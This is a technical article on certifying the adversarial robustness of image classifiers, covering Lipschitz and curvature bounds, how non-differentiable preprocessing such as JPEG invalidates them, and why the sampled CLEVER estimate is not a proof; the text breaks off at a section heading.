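# Certifying adversarial robustness when inputs pass through non-differentiable preprocessing

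## What a robustness certificate is, and why preprocessing complicates it

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a class, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make it return a different class even when a person would see no difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. Much of the work consists of attacks, which search for such perturbations. Certification instead tries to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction.

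Most such proofs rely on some regularity of the classifier, often a limit on how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. However, many systems alter the image before it reaches the network, for example by rounding its colours to a coarser scale or compressing it as a JPEG. Unlike a smoothly varying network, these steps can change their output abruptly when the image changes slightly, so a proof about the network does not automatically apply to the whole system.

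### Perturbations, norms and the attacker

The classifier f takes an input x, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. An attacker starts from an input x₀ and adds a perturbation δ. The attack is targeted if the attacker aims for one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any change of class counts as success.

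Calling δ small requires a norm, which is a measure of its size. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) explains the two that matter most here. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and raising every one of them by a single 8-bit level (1/255) gives an l∞ norm of about 0.004 but an l2 norm of about 1.5. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both. A robustness claim therefore means little without a stated norm. Even then, it leaves out changes that the norm measures badly, such as a slight rotation of the image, which changes many pixel values by a large amount.

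Certification research mostly assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. When there is a preprocessor, the attacker must know the preprocessor too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) grants the attacker full access to both the classifier and the defence, except for the random draws that a randomized defence makes at test time. Some tests in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) assume a weaker attacker, who knows the network but not the preprocessing. Such tests may show how a system fares against uninformed attackers, but they cannot show how far away the nearest adversarial example is, because that distance does not depend on the attacker's knowledge.

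Two quantities make this distance precise. The margin m(x) is the score of the class predicted at x₀ minus the score of a rival class, both evaluated at x. The prediction holds against that rival as long as m(x) stays positive. The robust radius is the size of the smallest perturbation of x₀, in a stated norm, that changes the prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a robust prediction can still be wrong, because the radius measures the distance to the nearest change of class. If an attacker has already tampered with x₀, a large radius may only mean that the correct class is far from x₀.

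### Four numbers that look alike

Papers on robustness report numbers in the same units, with similar names, that carry very different weight.

A certificate is a proved lower bound on the robust radius. If the certificate is 0.25, no attack, including any invented later, can change the prediction with a perturbation smaller than 0.25. In practice, the bound is usually loose. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for the common networks built from piecewise linear units. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify.

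A probabilistic certificate is a lower bound that holds except with a small, stated probability of error. If an adversarial example exists within the radius under test, the procedure must return "not verified" with a probability of at least, say, 99.9%. The randomness comes from the procedure's own sampling, not from the image, so the guarantee covers every input, including one that an adversary picked.

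A robustness estimate is meant to approximate a lower bound on the robust radius, but there is no proof that it lies below that radius. One example is CLEVER, a score computed from sampled gradients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and call it an estimate of the lower bound. The score is easy to mistake for a proven bound because its formula is a theorem, but one of the quantities in the formula is a statistical estimate.

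An attack distortion is the size of a successful perturbation found by an attack. Because that perturbation succeeds, its size is an upper bound on the robust radius. A better attack may lower this bound.

On a line, for one input and one norm, the order should be this:

```
0          certificate       robust radius       attack distortion
|---------------|------------------|---------------------|--------> size of perturbation
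           ?.............. robustness estimate ..............?
```

The certificate is a lower bound on the robust radius, and the attack distortion is an upper bound. A probabilistic certificate is also a lower bound, except for its stated chance of error. The estimate should be a lower bound too, but this is not guaranteed.

People often check an estimate by comparing it with the perturbation an attack needed. An estimate larger than that perturbation can't be a lower bound, but a smaller one isn't necessarily valid. The follow-up paper *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports an average l2 estimate of 0.057 on a small image network, for perturbations towards the class with the lowest score. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest l2 perturbation that works, needed 0.310 on average. A valid lower bound would be below the attack's result, but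 an overestimate could be too if the attack missed much smaller perturbations. For example, if the true radius of some image were 0.04, an estimate of 0.057 would be too high but still below an attack result of 0.310.

### The first-order bound

The simplest certificate for a smooth network takes a few lines. Fix a rival class and a ball of radius R around x₀, in the p-norm, and suppose that the margin m is continuously differentiable there. Take any perturbation δ whose norm is at most R. By the mean value theorem, some point on the segment from x₀ to x₀ + δ, at a fraction s of the way along, satisfies

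m(x₀ + δ) = m(x₀) + ∇m(x₀ + sδ) · δ.

Hölder's inequality limits the last term. For any two vectors u and v, the absolute value of u · v is at most ‖u‖_q ‖v‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of l∞ is l1, the sum of absolute values. Now let L be the largest value that ‖∇m(x)‖_q takes anywhere in the ball. Then

m(x₀ + δ) ≥ m(x₀) − L‖δ‖_p,

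and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖_p is less than m(x₀)/L. The prediction therefore holds against this rival for every perturbation smaller than

min(m(x₀)/L, R).

With several rival classes, one computes the bound for each and keeps the smallest.

With a margin of 2, L = 8 and R = 1, the certificate is 2/8 = 0.25, because the margin falls by at most 8 per unit of distance and so takes at least 0.25 units to reach zero. If R were 0.1, the certificate would drop to 0.1, since L bounds the gradient only inside the ball. Enlarging the ball raises that cap, but L can only stay the same or grow.

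The choice of norm changes the result considerably. Suppose 8 is the l2 norm of the gradient, and the gradient is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of the image above. Its l1 norm is then about 3,100, so the l∞ certificate is 2/3,100, or roughly 0.0006, which is about a sixth of one 8-bit level.

L is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the margin can change within the ball. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that for a differentiable function on a convex region, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm, so L can be found from gradients. Many networks use ReLU units, which return max(0, u) and have no derivative at u = 0. The original CLEVER paper extends the bound to these networks by replacing the gradient with one-sided directional derivatives. This works because a ReLU's slope changes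 abruptly at u = 0 but its value does not, whereas the argument fails for a function whose value jumps.

### Three preprocessors

The deployed system, or pipeline, computes f(h(x)), where h is the preprocessor. Three preprocessors recur in this literature. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), includes all three as ready-made defences.

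Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits. To reduce a value x between 0 and 1 to i bits, Xu and colleagues compute

h(x) = round((2ⁱ − 1)x) / (2ⁱ − 1).

With i = 3, the setting Guo and colleagues chose, the output takes one of eight levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The function is flat between thresholds and jumps by 1/7 at 1/14, 3/14, 5/14 and so on. With i = 1, the only threshold is 0.5, so 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1. The thresholds differ between implementations. The follow-up CLEVER paper, for example, sets the lower bits to zero, which truncates the value instead of rounding it as the formula above does.

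JPEG compression is more elaborate. As *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes, the encoder converts the colours to one brightness and two colour channels, subtracts 128, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as 64 coefficients for patterns of increasing fineness. It then divides each coefficient by an entry of a quantization table and rounds to the nearest integer. Decoding multiplies by the table again and undoes the transforms. The colour conversion and the cosine transform are both linear, so the obstacle is the rounding. With a table entry of 16, a coefficient of 23.9 comes back as 16, but a coefficient of 24.1 comes back as 32. Each coefficient depends on all 64 pixels of its block, so a tiny change to one pixel can push a coefficient past a rounding threshold and change the whole block.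 Lower quality settings use larger table entries, which make these jumps larger.

Thermometer encoding replaces each value with a row of zeros and ones. With l levels, position k of the row holds 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. In an example from Athalye and colleagues, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 at ten levels. The output h(x) has a different shape from x, whereas the other two preprocessors return an image that resembles the original.

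### Where the bound stops applying

Each of these functions contains a step that is constant except at thresholds, so its derivative is zero between thresholds and undefined at them. Automatic differentiation software returns zero for this step. Fardin and colleagues measured the gradient through standard JPEG at three quality settings and found that it was exactly zero at every pixel.

But the function jumps at its thresholds, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Under 1-bit reduction, the inputs 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.02 apart and their outputs are 1 apart, a rate of 50. For 0.4999 and 0.5001 the rate is 5,000, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach the threshold from opposite sides. The pipeline also has no finite L on any ball that contains a jump across which the margin changes. The usual rule for composed functions, that the Lipschitz constant of f(h(x)) is at most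 the product of the constants of f and h, gives no useful bound because the constant of h is infinite.

A classifier with one pixel and two classes shows what goes wrong when someone uses the formula anyway. Let the margin of f at pixel value z be 5.6 − 8z, and let x₀ = 0.45. For f alone, the margin is 2 and L is 8, so the certificate is 0.25, which is exact because f changes its prediction at 0.7. With 1-bit reduction in front of f, 0.45 rounds to 0, where the margin is 5.6, but any value just above 0.5 rounds to 1, where the margin is −2.4. The robust radius of the pipeline is therefore 0.05.

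Two mistakes are easy to make here. The first is to use the certificate of f for the whole pipeline. The proof behind that certificate is sound, but the radius it gives, 0.25, is five times too large for the pipeline. The second is to apply the formula to the pipeline with the gradients that the software returns. This gives L = 0, so m(x₀)/L is infinite and the "robust radius" is R, the size of the ball the analyst chose.

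Preprocessing can also increase the radius. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports an average l2 attack distortion of 1.38 for a classifier without colour reduction and 3.86 for one with 1-bit reduction. Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not establish the true radii, and the attack succeeded on every image in the 1-bit test. Still, they make it risky to use a figure for f as even a conservative figure for the pipeline.

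Zero gradients also hamper attackers, since most strong attacks follow the gradient towards a wrong class. Guo and colleagues wanted this effect. They thought a preprocessor should ideally be complex and non-differentiable, so that it is hard to attack even for someone who knows how it works. Gradient masking is any property that makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples but does not make the model robust. It affects upper and lower bounds on the robust radius differently. A weakened attack may find only a distortion far above the robust radius, or nothing at all, but any distortion it does find is still a valid upper bound. An estimate based on the same gradients can be too high, in which case it is not a valid lower bound. A staircase function in front of the network is enough to cause this overestimate. The standard fix is backward pass differentiable approximation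 (BPDA), which replaces the missing gradient with a usable one.

Anyone interpreting a robustness figure for a model f with preprocessing h needs to know whether the figure has been proved and whether it applies to f alone or to f(h(x)).

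## CLEVER: estimating a robust radius from sampled gradients

Computing the bound min(m(x₀)/L, R) requires the margin m(x₀) and L. One run of the network gives the margin. L is harder to compute because it is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, which has 784 dimensions for an MNIST digit and 150,528 for an image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, quickly finds the gradient at any single point, but it cannot be run at every point in the ball.

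CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) samples points in the ball and extrapolates from them. Weng and colleagues designed it to measure robustness without relying on any attack. Researchers at the time often compared networks by the distortion that some attack needed, so a network could look robust because the attack was weak. Among the provable alternatives, formal verification ran only on very small networks, and the available formula for a local bound covered only networks with a single hidden layer.

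### The algorithm

To score an input x₀ against one rival class, CLEVER proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R around x₀.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin by backpropagation and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the rest.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, that is, choose the parameters under which the observed maxima are most probable.
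6. Take the right end-point of the fitted distribution, the value it cannot exceed, as the estimate of L.
7. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The untargeted score repeats the procedure for every rival class and keeps the smallest result.

Suppose the margin is 2, the largest of the 500 maxima is 7.6, and the fitted distribution ends at 8. The score is then 2/8 = 0.25. Without the fit, the score would be the margin divided by the largest sampled norm, 2/7.6, or about 0.26. The fitted end-point cannot lie below the largest observation, because a distribution that ended below it would give it zero probability. The fit can therefore only lower the score, making it more cautious. Statistical theory is needed to determine how much lower the score should be.

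With these settings, scoring one image against one rival class requires 512,000 gradients. On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a compact ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3, so 500 batches take about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500.

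### Why a reverse Weibull distribution

The central limit theorem describes how sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of each quantity's distribution. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is its counterpart for maxima. Let F(y) be the probability that one sampled gradient norm is at most y. The largest of n independent samples is at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ. As n grows, this curve moves towards the upper end of the possible values and usually becomes steeper, so the theorem applies to a version that is shifted and rescaled for each n. If these rescaled curves converge to anything other than a single step, the limit must belong to one of three families.

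The Fréchet family describes maxima of quantities with heavy tails, where enormous values turn up now and then. The Gumbel family covers lighter tails, such as those of the normal distribution. Neither has an upper limit. The reverse Weibull family does, and its distribution function is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here a is the end-point, b sets the scale, and c describes how thinly the values spread just below a. The simplest example is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers falls short of 1 by more than t/n with probability (1 − t/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−t) as n grows. This limiting distribution is a reverse Weibull with c = 1, and we could recover the end-point of 1 from the shape of the maxima's distribution alone.

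If L is finite, the gradient norm cannot exceed it, so Weng and colleagues expect a limiting distribution with a finite end-point, which they identify with L. The argument supports this expectation but doesn't prove it, because boundedness rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family. The maxima of a bounded quantity can converge to a Gumbel distribution if values near the bound are rare enough. The theorem also applies only when a limiting distribution exists.

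The team checked the choice with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of the maxima and the fitted curve. A fit passed if its p-value was above 0.05. For ten of the eleven networks, at least 98% of the fits passed under every setting. The pass rate was as low as 93.3% for the other, an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose output is capped.

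These results are weaker support than they seem. Even if the curve were exactly right and the test well calibrated, about 5% of fits would fail by chance, so pass rates near 100% are too high. A likely reason is that the test compared each curve with the same 500 maxima used to fit it, which makes the standard p-values too high. The test also mainly measures fit in the bulk of the distribution, where the data are, while CLEVER uses only the end-point, which lies beyond them.

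### ReLU networks

Weng and colleagues prove that the bound also holds for ReLU networks. They consider the margin along the straight segment from x₀ to another point in the ball. The network is linear for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs, and there are finitely many combinations, so the margin along the segment consists of finitely many straight pieces. The mean value theorem applies to each piece. Because the margin is continuous, the changes over the pieces add up to the total change, so the largest slope bounds the average slope over the whole segment.

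Sampling can ignore the kinks between pieces, where the function may have no derivative. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) shows that the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network equals the gradient norm in one of its linear regions. Random points also miss the kinks with probability one, which helps because software can return a wrong gradient there. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0.

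However, the extreme value theory suits ReLU networks less well than the bound does. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of three ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a line, and three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions. The gradient is constant within each region, so a random point in the ball yields one of at most seven gradient norms. The probability of each norm is the share of the ball covered by the regions that have it. Weng and colleagues prove the general version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. With enough samples, the largest sampled norm almost always equals the largest possible one, and the distribution of the maximum collapses to a single step, which the theorem excludes. Larger networks have so many regions that the sampled norms can look continuous, which may be why the fits pass. L is still the gradient norm of one region,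 and the sample may contain no point from that region.

### How the scores compared with attacks

The experiments covered four networks for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and three for ImageNet, all with R = 5. For each image, the team computed CLEVER scores against three target classes: the one the network scored lowest, a random one, and the runner-up, which is usually the easiest target. They used 500 images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 100 for each ImageNet network.

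They then ran the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which minimises the l2 distortion, and the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) on the same images and targets. I-FGSM repeatedly shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction helps the attack, which keeps the l∞ distortion low. Both attacks eventually succeeded on every image.

The score was usually below the attack distortion, as a lower bound should be. In the l2 norm, the average score exceeded the average CW distortion in five of the 33 combinations of network and target. The table lists those five after four ordinary cases. "Plain" networks have no defence, and "one-layer" networks have a single hidden layer with the softplus activation, a smooth approximation of the ReLU.

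| Network | Rival class | Average CW distortion (l2) | Average CLEVER score (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | lowest score | 0.628 | 0.524 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | lowest score | 0.767 | 0.357 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | lowest score | 0.836 | 0.156 |
| MNIST, plain | lowest score | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | lowest score | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
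| MNIST, bounded ReLU | runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, one-layer | runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one-layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

In each of the last five rows, the average score exceeds the average distortion of successful attacks on the same images. This could not happen if every score were at or below its image's robust radius, so at least some scores in each of these rows are not lower bounds.

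Individual scores can be wrong even when their average is acceptable. For Inception-v3, the average score against the lowest-scoring class was safely below the CW average, yet the score exceeded the CW distortion on 25% of the images. This share was 23% for random targets and 15% for runner-up classes. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, it was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, but these percentages include only the errors that CW was strong enough to expose.

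The strength of the attack matters even more for the l∞ comparison. No l∞ score on the ImageNet networks exceeded either attack's distortion, but I-FGSM with the settings used could hardly have revealed a score below 0.01 that was too high. The smallest I-FGSM setting the team tried was 0.01, and the average I-FGSM distortions on these networks were 0.010 to 0.015. CW found smaller perturbations for MobileNet with runner-up targets, with an average l∞ size of 0.006, even though it was minimising a different norm.

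On the one-layer networks, CLEVER also failed to show that the runner-up class was the easiest target. On CIFAR-10, the average CW distortion fell from 1.123 for the lowest-scoring class to 0.262 for the runner-up, but the average CLEVER score fell only from 0.620 to 0.599. The runner-up's average score was therefore higher than the average distortion the attack needed, so CLEVER failed as a lower bound for that target. The MNIST network behaved similarly.

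Weng and colleagues used bounded ReLUs to test whether CLEVER could evaluate a defence. On MNIST, with the lowest-scoring class as the target, bounded ReLUs raised the average CLEVER score from 1.257 to 3.312, and Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign of greater robustness. But the CW distortion fell from 2.377 to 2.349, and it also fell for the other two kinds of target. This network also had the worst Weibull fits and was the only one whose score still changed noticeably as the number of batches grew. These results suggest that the sampled gradients missed the parts of the ball where the function is steep. One possible cause is that a bounded ReLU is flat above its cap as well as below zero, so more of its units contribute no gradient at a random point.

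CLEVER improved greatly on an older statistical method, proposed by Wood and Zhang in 1996, which estimates a Lipschitz constant from the slopes between random pairs of points. On the plain CIFAR-10 network, the older method put the l2 radius for the lowest-scoring class at 2.630, three times the CW distortion. The slope between two points reflects only the part of the gradient that lies along the line joining them. In 3,072 dimensions, a random line is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slopes are far too small. CLEVER avoids this by measuring the whole gradient at each point.

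### What sampling cannot rule out

No finite sample of gradients can prove an upper limit on the gradient, whatever distribution one fits to it. In one dimension, for example, suppose the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, x₀ = 0, and the margin at x₀ is 0.5. The margin's slope is no steeper than 1 except in a band of width 0.000002 starting at 0.1, where the margin drops by 1, a slope of magnitude 500,000. The prediction changes inside the band, so the robust radius is about 0.1.

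The band takes up one millionth of the interval, so the chance that all 512,000 samples miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 60%. In those runs, every observed slope is at most 1, so a well-fitting curve ends near 1 and gives a score near 0.5, five times the robust radius. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would not detect the problem, because no sample fell in the band. As the band narrows, the ramp turns into a jump, which is the case Ian Goodfellow used in his objection to CLEVER.

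Any finite number of samples can miss a small steep region, and extreme value theory does not rule this out because it describes the limit as the number of samples goes to infinity. A probabilistic certificate would need a stated bound on the chance of such a miss for every possible network and input. CLEVER has no such bound, and neither does the later second-order version, which samples curvature.

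High dimensions make the problem worse, particularly when the ball is much larger than the score. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to rᵈ, so when d is large, nearly all of it lies just inside the surface. With 784 dimensions and R = 5, the nearest of 512,000 uniform samples typically lies about 4.92 from the image. The average score in the worst MNIST case is 3.312, and the chance that a given sample lands within that distance of the image is about one in 10¹⁴⁰. CLEVER thus treats an inner region as safe based on gradients from a thin outer shell.

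Certifying a radius of 0.25 requires only the largest gradient within 0.25 of the image, so with an exact L, a ball that is too large only makes the certificate looser. A sampled estimate can err in either direction. The score comes out too low, which is safe, if the network is steeper near the shell, but it may come out too high if the network is steeper near the image.

Suppose the gradient norm peaks at the image and falls off with the square of the distance. In 784 dimensions, the largest of 512,000 samples is then only about 3% of the way from the value at the surface to the peak. The maxima do follow a reverse Weibull distribution, but its shape parameter c is 392, which makes it almost indistinguishable from a Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel distribution has no end-point, and 500 maxima are too few to locate the reverse Weibull's end-point with any precision.

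### Comparison with exact Lipschitz constants

Comparing the estimated L with the true one tests the score more directly than attacks do, and Jordan and Dimakis made this possible for small ReLU networks. Their method, LipMIP, gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. It encodes both the network's output and its backpropagation as linear constraints on these variables, and a standard solver then finds the largest gradient norm. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound on L.

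The drawback is running time, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Jordan and Dimakis prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate L for every ReLU network, even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Their proof assumes a standard hypothesis about the difficulty of logic problems. If that hypothesis is true, a fast method such as CLEVER must estimate L poorly for some networks.

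Jordan and Dimakis ran several methods on two kinds of small network. The first kind had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. For it, they used l∞ balls of radius 0.1. The second kind had ten inputs and was trained on synthetic data.

| Method | Guarantee for L | Time, MNIST | Error in L, MNIST | Error in L, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient norm | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |
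| CLEVER | none | 20.6 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69.2 s | 0 | 0 |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |

On MNIST, CLEVER's estimate of L was 37% too low, which makes the resulting score 59% larger than m(x₀)/L. The score may still be below the robust radius, since m(x₀)/L is often well below it, but this is not guaranteed. The extrapolation helped little. A simple maximum over random points was 42% too low, so CLEVER's extra computation closed only about an eighth of the gap.

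Fast-Lip, published a few months after CLEVER by some of the same researchers, works out the range of inputs that each ReLU can receive within the ball. This shows that some units are always active there and others always inactive, and the method assumes the worst case for the rest. On the MNIST network, it gave a proven bound about 10,000 times faster than CLEVER gave an estimate. The resulting certificate is 61% of m(x₀)/L on that network, but only about 20% on the synthetic data.

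A later comparison was much more favorable to CLEVER. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) computes L with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result and so accounts for rounding errors. The method repeatedly halves the input region along every dimension and discards the parts that cannot contain the steepest gradient. A case study tracked L during the training of small regression networks with one input. CLEVER almost always underestimated L slightly, with an average error of about −1%. At epoch 251, however, it returned about 127, while its estimates at every other epoch were below 4. The interval computation showed that this spike was wrong.

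Overestimating the Lipschitz constant L because of a gradient spike is less dangerous than underestimating it. An overestimate makes the score too small to be useful, but the score is still a valid lower bound. Even a slight underestimate can make the score invalid, though an error of 1% will seldom matter in practice.

The difference between −37% and −1% probably has more to do with the test problems than with CLEVER. Half a million samples cover a one-dimensional interval densely but barely cover a 784-dimensional ball. Zhou and colleagues also tested an MNIST network with 784 inputs, where CLEVER's error was practically zero. But the ball had a radius of only 0.001, and the validated method found the exact constant without halving the region once, so the gradient norm must have been the same throughout the ball and a single sample would have found it. CLEVER was 13% too low in a harder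 case, a network with two inputs and a ball of radius one ten-millionth placed where two ReLUs switch. LipMIP, which loses its exactness to floating-point rounding at that scale, was 87% too low.

### Certified local bounds today

Since CLEVER, researchers have mostly tried to make proven bounds on L tighter or faster to compute. Bhowmick and colleagues compute the exact constant for any p-norm, whereas LipMIP in its basic form handles l1 and l∞. Their method splits the ball according to which ReLUs are active, bounds the gradient in each part, and keeps splitting the part with the largest bound. It can stop at any time with a valid upper bound. Like Fast-Lip, *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) separates the ReLUs that never switch within the ball from those that might. For those that might, it puts linear upper and lower bounds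 on the possible gradients and passes these bounds backwards through the layers.

For the l2 norm, many methods build on LipSDP, which derives a bound by solving one large matrix optimisation problem that covers all layers. The computation required rises steeply with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) breaks the problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. It also uses the size of the ball to work out which inputs the units in each layer can receive, and narrows the range of possible slopes accordingly. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the exact gradient norm at the ball's centre.

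The largest networks in Xu and Sivaranjani's scaling experiments had 70 layers of up to 120 units, about 8,400 units in total, with a time limit of one hour. LipSDP could handle the larger networks only by splitting them into ten-layer pieces and multiplying the bounds for the pieces. Another method crashed on the smallest of these larger networks, which had 30 layers of 60 units. In 2020, LipMIP had handled only three hidden layers. However, the networks in the scaling experiments were fully connected, had random weights and took only five inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani also bounded networks trained on MNIST, which have 784 inputs. CLEVER had run on ImageNet networks with about 150,000 inputs in 2018.

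This difference in scale explains why CLEVER still has a place in the literature. Bhowmick and colleagues list its guarantee as "heuristic", as do Jordan and Dimakis. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER as scalable and often close to the true local constant in practice, but without a formal certificate. They credit LipSDP and LipMIP with much stronger guarantees but note that both require considerably more computation.

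## Curvature-based bounds: from an estimate to a proof

CLEVER's weak point is its estimate of L. The gradient at the input is known exactly, so a bound on how fast the gradient can change also bounds the gradient at every other point of the ball. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, measures this rate of change, or curvature.

In October 2018, Weng and colleagues used this idea to develop a second robustness estimate, again based on sampling. In 2020, other researchers replaced the samples with a proven bound on the Hessian, which turned the estimate into a certificate.

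### Deriving the second-order bound

Suppose the margin m is twice continuously differentiable in the ball of radius R around x₀, in the p-norm. Taylor's theorem says that for any perturbation δ in the ball, some point on the segment from x₀ to x₀ + δ, at a fraction s of the way along, satisfies

m(x₀ + δ) = m(x₀) + ∇m(x₀) · δ + ½ δᵀH(x₀ + sδ)δ,

where H is the Hessian. The gradient here is the one at x₀. Only the last term depends on an unknown point.

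Let b be the dual norm of the gradient at x₀, ‖∇m(x₀)‖_q. By Hölder's inequality, the middle term is at least −b‖δ‖_p. Let a be the largest norm of the Hessian in the ball, where the norm of H is the largest q-norm that Hv can have when v has p-norm 1. In the l2 case, this is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The last term is then at least −½a‖δ‖_p², so

m(x₀ + δ) ≥ m(x₀) − b‖δ‖_p − ½a‖δ‖_p².

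Solving the quadratic for the point where the right-hand side reaches zero gives the certificate

min((−b + √(b² + 2a·m(x₀))) / a, R).

With a margin of 1, b = 2 and a = 4, the radius is (−2 + √12)/4, or about 0.366, provided R is at least that large. At this distance, the gradient term accounts for 0.732 of the margin and the curvature term for the other 0.268. For a linear margin, a is zero and the fraction becomes 0/0, but the equivalent form 2m(x₀)/(b + √(b² + 2a·m(x₀))) reduces to m(x₀)/b.

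Weng and colleagues' printed theorem defines b with the p-norm, but their proof requires the dual norm. The two norms are the same when p = 2, the only case in their second-order experiment, but can differ greatly for other values of p. For example, a linear margin that equals 1 at x₀ and has a slope of 0.1 in each of 100 inputs has an l∞ robust radius of 0.1, because the l1 norm of its gradient is 10. The printed definition would use the gradient's l∞ norm, which is 0.1, and give a radius of 10. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) gives an equivalent bound with the dual norm.

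A curvature-based bound still needs the gradient term. Without it, the example would give a radius of √(2/4), or 0.707, almost twice the proved radius. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) warns of this mistake in work that derives robustness radii from the flatness of the loss. Wherever the gradient is nonzero, quadratic and cubic terms alone cannot give a bound that holds for every small perturbation, so the "certified" radius can be false.

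### When the first-order bound is better

The second-order bound is not always larger. With the same margin of 1, the first-order bound m(x₀)/L is 0.25 if L = 4 but 0.4 if L = 2.5, and 0.4 is better than 0.366. In general, the second-order radius is at least as large when

a ≤ 2L(L − b)/m(x₀).

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives an equivalent condition. Curvature helps most when the function is much steeper elsewhere in the ball than at the input, so that *L* is well above *b*. It helps less when the gradient oscillates. For example, a margin whose slope swings rapidly between 1.5 and 2.5 has high curvature, so a bound based on *a* allows for a slope that keeps growing, even though the actual slope never exceeds 2.5.

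When only a and b are known, the second-order bound always gives a larger radius than the first-order bound. The gradient norm at distance r could be as large as b + ar, so the first-order bound has to use that value over the whole distance, which gives a radius of 0.309 in the example. The second-order bound uses the average over the distance, b + ½ar, which gives 0.366.

The bound also requires a smooth network. Consider the margin 1 − x − 9·ReLU(x − 0.1) at x₀ = 0. Its slope there is −1, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Using a = 0 gives a radius of 1, but the slope steepens to −10 at 0.1 and the margin reaches zero at 0.19. A kink invalidates a curvature bound much as a rounding step invalidates a gradient bound. For this reason, Weng and colleagues limit the theorem to networks with smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid and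 softplus.

### Second-order CLEVER

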